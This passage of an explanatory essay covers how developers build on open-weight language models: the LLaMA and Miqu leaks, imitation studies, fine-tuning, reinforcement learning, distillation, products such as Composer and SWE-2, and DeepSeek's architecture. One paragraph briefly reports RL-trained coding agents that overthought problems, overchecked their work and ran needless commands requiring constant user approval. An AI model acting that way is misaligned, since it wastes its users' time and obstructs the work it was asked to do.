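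His best argument was that improvements add up. A LoRA correction costs around $100 and takes less than a day. One person can train a correction for following instructions, another can add one for dialogue, and a third can add one for using tools, so the model becomes *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₃*A*₃. Each correction is narrow, but many cheap ones together could change the model as thoroughly as expensive training would. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch, meanwhile, discards both the old pretraining and everything people have added to it. Sernau expected small models to overtake large ones because people could improve them faster.

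This works well only while everyone keeps the same base model, because a correction fits the particular *W* it was trained on and is generally useless on a model with different weights. Volunteers who switch to a better base model also have to retrain their corrections, although they can keep their training data. And corrections only close the gap if they supply the abilities the small model lacks. Sernau's evidence that they do was largely that users could hardly tell the best open chatbots from ChatGPT. He relied on Vicuna and on Koala, a similar Berkeley model that users liked at least as much as ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons.

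### The test at Berkeley

Koala's seven creators and one other researcher checked this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), which appeared later that month. They trained GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of its output. Most of that output came from ShareGPT, as Vicuna's training data had. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. The researchers also ran standard tests of knowledge and programming.

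The crowd workers liked the imitations, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The standard tests gave a very different picture. General imitation data did not improve the models on any of them, and more data didn't help. The clearest numbers are for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17 | 20 |
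| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. General imitation lowered both models' scores, while training on a small amount of closely targeted data closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT.

The models had learned mostly style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Nearly all of the imitations' answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the original model's. In one example, the imitation explained a technical point in machine learning with the same structure and confidence as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant expertise would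 easily miss the error.

Larger base models improved the scores substantially, so Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They thought companies with better pretraining had a real advantage, and that companies that fine-tuned someone else's base model on their own data were easier to copy.

The study was limited to simple training on ChatGPT's answers, without reinforcement learning, and to base models of no more than 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can also raise test scores when the data suits the test. Touvron and colleagues lifted LLaMA-65B from 63.4% to 68.9% on MMLU with brief instruction training. That fits the Natural Questions result, where targeted data helped but general conversation data didn't.

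So the study is strong evidence against Sernau's claim that cheap additions had nearly closed the gap, at least with the methods of early 2023. It is not evidence that open weights don't matter, because if most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, a published base model gives followers the part they can't cheaply make themselves.

### The Miqu leak

A Mistral model leaked in a similar way in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its API. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

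In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through someone the developer trusted, not through a break-in. But the Miqu leak mattered much less. The leaked copy was quantized, which made it a worse starting point for further training, and nobody had a licence to use it. Mistral had also released Mixtral under Apache 2.0 the month before, so most developers had a good legal alternative. When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, nothing comparable was available for anyone to download.

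### What the LLaMA leak changed

The leak immediately gave individuals access to a model about as good as GPT-3, which had been available only through OpenAI and its partners. It also let thousands of people learn how to compress, run and post-train a large model by doing it. Companies gained less, because they couldn't legally sell anything built on LLaMA.

Some of the work credited to the leak probably didn't depend on it. The Stanford group thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked it for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights, which suggests that the group had official access. Universities could have made Vicuna and Koala with official access too. Touvron and colleagues had also published a description of LLaMA's design and training data, which helped anyone with enough computing power to train a similar model. The leak mattered most to people who would never have received approval,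 and to volunteer developers who needed many users to test their software.

The leak hardly affected the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the torrent appeared, too soon for the leak to have contributed to it. As with the open copies of GPT-3, the leaders already had stronger models. They could learn from volunteers' methods for running models with less computing power, but LoRA was already public. Within a few weeks, the wider field moved much closer to the leaders, whose positions relative to each other stayed about the same.

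The leak's influence on Meta's own plans is harder to judge. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta was already leaning towards openness before the leak. On the day LLaMA launched, Fortune (2023) quoted Zuckerberg as writing that Meta was "committed to this open model of research", and Touvron and colleagues planned to release larger models. But this openness was meant for researchers, and Meta was still sending takedown notices in late March. By June VentureBeat was reporting that Meta intended to offer a commercial version despite the senators' questions. By then Meta had seen its approval process fail and a large community form around its model at no cost to itself. That probably made a commercial release more attractive, but Meta might have done the same without a leak, since it also wanted an answer to ChatGPT.

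## How a developer builds on another developer's weights

In 2023, a few hundred dollars of training turned LLaMA into Alpaca and Vicuna, which imitated ChatGPT's style but had little more knowledge than LLaMA. Developers have since learned to change published models much more deeply. They can continue a model's pretraining on new text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, apply reinforcement learning, or use a strong open model to train a smaller one. Most commercial products combine several of these methods. In each case, developers start from someone else's model, called the base model, and skip the original pretraining run.

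### The saving in computation

A common rule puts the arithmetic in a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

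A follower who trains that model on another 10 billion tokens needs far fewer:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²² operations

That is 1,560 times less, which is the ratio between the two amounts of text, because the parameter count cancels out. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule includes only the parameters that process each token.

The rule leaves out many other costs. Meta also paid for experiments, failed runs, and collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens. The follower avoids those costs, but it has to find its own 10 billion tokens, and good examples in a specialised field can cost more than the computing. It will also have failed runs of its own, and it needs enough machines to hold the whole model in memory, however short the training.

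Reinforcement learning most changes how much computing a developer needs to build on another's weights. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token, and an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only one score. The developer can also continue training for as long as the model improves and the money lasts. By 2026, at least one such developer seems to have used more computing for its own training than had gone into the base model.

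### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining, the usual way to add knowledge, uses the same next-token prediction as the original run, but on text the follower has chosen, such as source code or mathematics. For *Llemma* (2023), Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues started with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens of mathematical papers, web pages and code, which by the rule above takes about 10²² operations. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 12% to 25%. Google's closed Minerva model scored about 28% with nearly twice as many parameters.

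A larger and more recent case is Composer 2, a programming model from the code-editor company Cursor. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared candidate base models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to track a program's state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It picked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Cursor then trained it on data that was mostly code, first in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, up to 256,000.

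To test whether continued pretraining still matters after reinforcement learning, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put them all through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. Three copies of one model are a small sample, but the result suggests that the gains from the two stages add up.

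The main danger is that the model can forget what it already knew, because training changes the weights that hold its other abilities. Training only on code, for example, does nothing to preserve everyday reasoning. When Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 on code and mathematics for *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), adjusting all the weights taught the model more than LoRA's small corrections did, but also damaged its other skills more. To limit forgetting, developers usually mix some general text into the training data, which takes more computing.

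Continued training can use nearly as much data as the original run. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training its own Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2's original run used 15.5 trillion tokens.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind Alpaca and Vicuna, trains a model on examples of good answers. These examples cost more per token than raw text because a person or a strong model has to write them, but a developer may need very few.

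Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tested in *s1* (2025) how few examples are needed to fine-tune a model to reason. They collected about 59,000 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answers. They kept 1,000 of these examples, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost around $20 to rent.

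| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Trained on 1,000 random questions | 1,000 | 36.7 | 52.0 |
| Trained on all the questions | 59,000 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Undisclosed | 44.6 | 73.3 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. s1-32B achieved its score with a technique that made it reason for longer. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software deleted the stopping signal and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. Without this technique, it scored 50.0% on AIME, still well ahead of the model trained on random questions.

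AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the improvement from 26.7% to 56.7% is nine more correct answers. That gain over the base model is probably too large to be luck, and s1-32B also improved on GPQA. The difference between training on 1,000 chosen examples and on all 59,000 is within noise. s1-32B beat o1-preview on AIME but stayed far behind it on GPQA, which depends more on knowing science, and 1,000 examples can't teach much science. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples mostly got it to reason at length.

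Two differences from s1 help explain why the ChatGPT imitations tested at Berkeley had gained so little. They were built on LLaMA, a much weaker base than s1's Qwen2.5-32B, and their training examples showed only polished answers, without the reasoning steps.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but it does not need example answers. Cursor trained Composer 2 by having the model attempt each programming problem several times in a working copy of the code, then reinforcing the choices made in attempts that scored above average.

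Suppose, in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, that the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Relative to that average, the passing attempts count as +0.75 and the failing ones as −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A base model that solves a problem once in ten tries has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with 0.8% for one that solves it once in a thousand tries. The same reinforcement learning is therefore far more productive on a stronger base, which is a good reason to build on the best model available.

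The cost of training an existing model further varies widely. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million it had reported for training V3. Cursor did proportionally much more training for Composer 2.5, which it built on Kimi K2.5 and released in May 2026. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), that training accounted for 85% of the model's total computing.

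If that total includes all of Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor's share was about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as much as Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2.5 had seen about 30.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion parameters active, so its pretraining took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would be 15% of the total. The estimate is rough, because Cursor may have counted differently. On these figures, the free base saved Cursor about 15% of the computing, compared with more than 99.9% in the Llama example. It also saved Cursor the months of pretraining, and the data and expertise needed for it.

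Reinforcement learning also teaches unwanted habits. Cursor noticed that its model left long trains of thought in code comments and sometimes ignored every tool except the terminal, so the company added rewards and penalties to correct this. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had similar trouble. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had received about 100 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor on the same pretrained base. It scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, but it also overthought problems, checked its own work excessively, and ran so many complex commands that users had to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds.

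### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this by giving the model many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A base model with *p* = 2% almost always fails on a single try but has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. If training raises *p* to 60%, users will notice a large improvement, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

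Yue, Chen and colleagues ran such tests on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models on a mathematics test, the base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Training seems to have made the models use a few successful approaches more often and stop using others that occasionally worked.

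In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Qwen already tended to work through problems in computer code, which helped it solve them, and almost any reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. Experiments that use only Qwen can therefore make a training method look much better than it is.

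Longer training gives more encouraging results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training, and concluded that the model was reaching correct solutions it hadn't reached before. In *SWE-1.7* (July 2026), Pan, Baronio and colleagues disputed the idea of a "post-training ceiling", because their model improved a great deal even though its base, Kimi K2.7, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

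These findings are compatible. Short runs on familiar mathematics problems seem mainly to bring out what the base model can already do, while long runs on varied tasks can add to it. Cursor and Cognition were describing their own products, and neither company's result rules out that the base model would have succeeded with thousands more attempts. Whether training adds abilities or only brings them out hardly matters to a company selling a coding assistant, because a customer won't read through 256 answers to find the right one. It matters more for the frontier, because if a follower mostly draws out what a base model already contains, the quality of the published base limits how far the follower can go.

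### Distilling a strong open model into a smaller one

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. With open weights, a follower can download both, run the teacher as much as it likes, and use the output without breaking a closed developer's terms of service.

DeepSeek provided the best-known example when it released R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned six existing models, four Qwen and two Llama, on about 800,000 training examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these six models.

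| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 63.6 | 60.0 |
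| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 79.2 | 75.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored six times as high as GPT-4o on the competition problems and about the same as it on the science questions. The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. None of the students matched R1 or o1 on either test. Results still depended on the base model, as the Qwen students did better at mathematics for their size and the largest Llama student did best on science.

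DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 26 points lower than the distilled version of the same size. For a small model, learning from a strong teacher's reasoning takes less compute and works better than learning to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, let a student solve problems that its base failed to solve in many attempts. But somebody has to train the teacher first, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger bases and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

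Distillation is harder for tasks that require the teacher to act, not only write. To record a model repairing software, a developer normally needs a working installation of every program involved so that the model can run its changes. At Nvidia, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this work in *From SWE-Zero to SWE-Hero*. They first trained students on many recordings of strong open-weight models reading and editing code without running it, then on a more targeted set in which the teachers ran the code.

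Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he writes that during post-training, models are coming to learn more from their own experience and less from the smartest available teacher.

### Commercial products built on open weights

The first companies to sell such products were reluctant to discuss the products' origins. On 29 October 2025, Cursor released its first Composer model and Cognition's Windsurf released SWE-1.5. Willison (2025) reported that when a Cursor researcher was asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, the researcher replied that "our primary focus is on RL post-training". Cognition said that SWE-1.5 was built on a "leading open-source base model" but, Willison noted, wouldn't say which. Many outsiders thought it was Zhipu's GLM-4.6.

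The secrecy did not last. In March 2026 people reported that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had not mentioned at the launch. Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor and saying that it was using the model through an "authorized commercial partnership" with the hosting company Fireworks AI, according to a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor named the base in its technical report, and Cognition has since named the base of each new model:

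| Derived model | Date | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | The same, with more computing |
| SWE-1.7 (Cognition) | July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 | Reinforcement learning |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reinforcement learning |
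| SWE-2 Flash (Cognition) | November 2026 | Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines | Continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning |
| SWE-2.1 (Cognition) | November 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reinforcement learning |

Cognition calls the first stage of SWE-2 Flash's training "mid-training". *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 60.1% on DeepSWE, up from 17.4% for its base, Inkling-Small, and 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 3.2%. The FrontierCode score is slightly higher than SWE-2's, though SWE-2 has ten times as many parameters. Inkling-Small had been a weak coding model, so it had more to gain than Kimi K3.

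A follower also inherits behaviour it may not want. After launching SWE-1.7, Cognition wrote that concerns about Chinese base models were real, because Kimi K2.7 had completed 87% of a set of tasks that other models refuse on human-rights grounds. The company gave SWE-1.7 specific training to correct this. Such training can only fix problems the developer has thought to test for.

A developer that improves another's open weights doesn't necessarily release the new weights publicly. Cursor sells Composer through its own products, and Cognition plans to share SWE-2 Flash's weights only with selected partners and researchers, citing the risk of cyberattacks.

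### From Llama to Qwen

Most derived models are much smaller than these and come from researchers, hobbyists and companies adapting a model for their own use. Until 2024, they usually started from Llama. Lambert recalls that when it was the best open model, "everyone in the U.S. and China did science on Llama", and says the default is now Qwen. MIT Technology Review reported that by August 2025 more than 40% of new language-model derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Qwen and about 15% on Llama. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that 63% of the new derivatives uploaded that September were based on Chinese models.

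These counts reflect what people like to experiment with, but they are weak evidence of how useful the results are. Uploaders themselves report which model theirs is based on, a compressed copy can count as a new model, and a file that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one. The counts also omit derived models that companies keep private, such as Composer and the SWE models.

Qwen's wide range of models probably explains much of its popularity. Alibaba publishes many small versions that a university can train on a single machine, mostly under a permissive licence. Lambert was surprised to find that, at the largest sizes, other model families are far more widely adopted than Qwen. That fits the commercial cases, where Cursor and Cognition mostly chose Kimi.

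Adapting a model well is still difficult. Lambert sees a general lack of good published methods for post-training a model on specialised tasks. In the developer survey that Mozilla published in 2026, 18% named fine-tuning or customising as a problem with open models, and 17% said performance was not good enough.

### Whether a derived model can pass the frontier

Derived models often beat their bases by a wide margin. They have also beaten the best closed models on individual tests. The clearest case is in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which compared the model with its base and with several closed models:

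| Test | Kimi K3 (the base) | SWE-2 | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 74.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.4 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 57.9 (GPT-6 Astra) |

SWE-2 came first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures work on a computer's command line. But all the leading models scored around 90%, so the test barely distinguished them. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning had added about five points on every test, which was enough to win only where the base model was already close to the leaders.

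Composer 2.5 had similarly mixed results in outside testing by Artificial Analysis. It ranked first on one difficult software test and third on the firm's overall index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Models tend to do better on their developers' own tests. Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' work. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor got only 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 when it ran the test itself, so some of the apparent gain on that test may come from the software around the model.

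Cognition released SWE-2.1 less than eleven weeks after SWE-2. Both models start from Kimi K3, so the newer one shows how much a follower can still get out of the same weights. Moonshot had meanwhile separately trained K3 further to make Kimi K3.1. The scores below are from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026).

| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
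| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 66.0 (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 77.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| SWE Marathon | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

SWE-2.1 beat Moonshot's own update on four of the five tests, with its largest lead on FrontierCode, which Cognition designed. It trailed the best closed model in the comparison on all five, by 6 to 22 points, and the comparison left out Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.2. So a developer building on another's weights can beat both the base model and its maker's own update in a field it specialises in, but no derived model has yet led across a broad set of tests, even within programming.

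One reason is that the leaders do the same kind of post-training on their own base models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, adds that reinforcement learning now depends on access to the real tasks people give AI agents, which favours companies with popular products such as Claude Code and Codex. This is a problem for a laboratory that only publishes weights, but less so for Cursor and Cognition, which have many programmers as customers. Cursor modelled its training environments closely on real sessions in its editor.

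Computing power was the tighter limit for Cursor. When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, it said that each increase in computing power had produced a better model and that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It then stopped relying on open-weight models as a base. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor's next model would be trained from scratch, with ten to twenty times as much computing power as its earlier ones, and would be useful beyond programming. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told customers that the company would compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model*.

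Some companies prefer to train their own base model from scratch. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without any open training datasets or text deliberately generated by other models, and processed all its sources in-house. This gives a developer more control over what its model learns, but doesn't guarantee a better model. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that SpaceXAI has trained its Grok models on tens of thousands of GPUs and worked with Cursor on Grok 4.5. In Cognition's November comparison, the later Grok 4.7 lost on four of the five tests to SWE-2.1, which was built on freely downloadable weights.

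## Model designs and training methods passed on with the weights

A company that trains its own model from scratch can still learn a lot from a rival's release. The files that come with the weights specify the model's architecture exactly, and many developers also publish a report on how they trained it. DeepSeek's releases have been the most influential. Moonshot, Mistral and Zhipu have all pretrained large models using designs that DeepSeek published first.

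### What the files give away

Weights are useless without the model's design, so a release includes a small configuration file with details such as the number and width of the layers, and often the code that runs the model. For *LongStraw* (2026), a project on reinforcement learning with very long texts, outside researchers read the configuration of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and learned that 21 of its 78 layers select which earlier tokens to attend to, while the other 57 reuse a nearby layer's selection.

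A developer that releases a model's weights also reveals its architecture, even without describing it. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 without a technical report. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka examined the model's files and found that it used DeepSeek V3's architecture, but with half as many experts, each twice as large. Raschka thinks Mistral probably trained the model from scratch, since it uses Mistral's own tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

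The files contain much less information about training than about the model's design. They don't show the learning rate, the order of the training data, or how a program scored the model's answers. Followers get these details from reports, which a developer could publish without the weights, though DeepSeek published both.

### How DeepSeek saves computing and memory

DeepSeek changed the usual proportions of an existing design, the mixture of experts. In most layers of V3, the largest block of weights consists of 256 small networks called experts. A router scores them for each token and runs the best eight, plus one shared expert that always runs. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for the largest Llama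 3.1, which V3 outperformed.

Earlier designs such as Mixtral had a few large experts. Choosing two experts from eight allows 28 combinations, while choosing eight from 256 allows about 400 trillion, so each small expert can specialise more narrowly. But a router may keep picking the same experts, leaving the machines that hold the others idle. Developers had usually discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training loss, which can make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead lowers the scores of overused experts a little and raises those of underused ones.

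Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, saves memory. Attention is the part of a layer that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. For each token the model computes two rows of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them so that it needn't compute them again. MLA stores one compressed row instead and reconstructs the keys and values from it. V3 keeps 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each:

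61 × 576 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes, or 70 kilobytes per token

*How DeepSeek Did It* gives 328 kilobytes of memory per token for Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Both models use an older method in which groups of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) share keys and values. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes and Llama 66. A company using V3 can therefore serve more users or process longer documents on the same machines.

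The third saving comes from using lower-precision arithmetic in training. Most developers used 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the resulting error in the training loss at under 0.25%.

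Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The previous standard method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should score, and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It has the main model attempt each problem several times and compares every score *r* with the group's:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

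In the earlier example of two passes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass counts as +1.73 instead of +0.75 and each failure as −0.58 instead of −0.25. GRPO removes the memory and computing that the second model needed, though the main model has to write more attempts per problem. DeepSeek first described it in a 2024 paper on mathematics and later used it for R1.

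### What V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It estimated the training cost by multiplying the total chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
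| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

That is just under two months' work for the whole cluster. Many people took the total as the cost of creating V3, though DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and all the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs. Heise's *DeepSeek* reports that SemiAnalysis thought the published figure was probably only a small part of the actual cost.

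The $5.6 million figure is more useful as an estimate of what another company would pay to repeat the final run if it already had the data and knew what to do. Even then, it would need a very good engineering team. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, only three to five other laboratories had carried out many of DeepSeek's optimizations well. But a follower can now skip some of the research that the figure excludes, because DeepSeek published the results.

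### Who copied which architecture

Developers were copying each other's designs well before V3. Meta's researchers built the first LLaMA from known parts, including one from Google's closed PaLM model and one from EleutherAI's open GPT-NeoX. Others then copied LLaMA's entire design. When the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, an outside developer noticed that it had LLaMA's architecture with two sets of weights renamed. 01.AI agreed to restore the original names and said it had trained the weights itself. Because Yi used LLaMA's design, software written for LLaMA could run it with little change. DeepSeek's first language model, released the same month, largely followed LLaMA's design too.

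| Model | Date | What it took over | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | November 2023 | LLaMA's architecture | Almost none |
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | Most of LLaMA's architecture | Number of layers, attention in the largest version |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | DeepSeek V3's architecture | More experts, half the attention heads |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | DeepSeek V3's architecture | Fewer and larger experts, image input |
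| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | MLA and two other DeepSeek methods | Fewer and larger attention heads |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | MLA, in 24 of 93 layers | Moonshot's own attention method in the other 69 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | August 2026 | MLA | Follows Kimi K2's findings on attention heads |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | DeepSeek's sparse attention, in the same 24 layers | Otherwise like K3 |

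Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, has explained why the company kept the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 for Kimi K2. Before training K2, Moonshot tested many alternatives, and at best they matched V3's design. Moonshot was already taking two risks, a much larger model and a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) called Muon. It did not want a third, so it changed only four of V3's settings. The most important changes were raising the number of experts from 256 to 384 and cutting the attention heads from 128 to 64. Liu estimated that the extra experts made each chip read 2.5 gigabytes more at every step of writing an answer, while the smaller attention part saved 5 gigabytes. K2 has 1.5 times as many parameters as V3 and costs no more to run.

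V3 gave Moonshot a design that it knew worked at full scale, because the model was already in use. A paper alone gives weaker evidence, since outsiders can't try the model. Moonshot still searched for a design itself and paid for the experiments.

Zhipu had more trouble with MLA. In trial runs for *GLM-5* (2026), MLA trained with Muon scored 33.5 on a programming test, compared with 38.5 for the older shared-key method. Applying Muon to each attention head separately raised the MLA score to 36.7. Zhipu also concluded that DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit the H800, and used a third fewer for other hardware.

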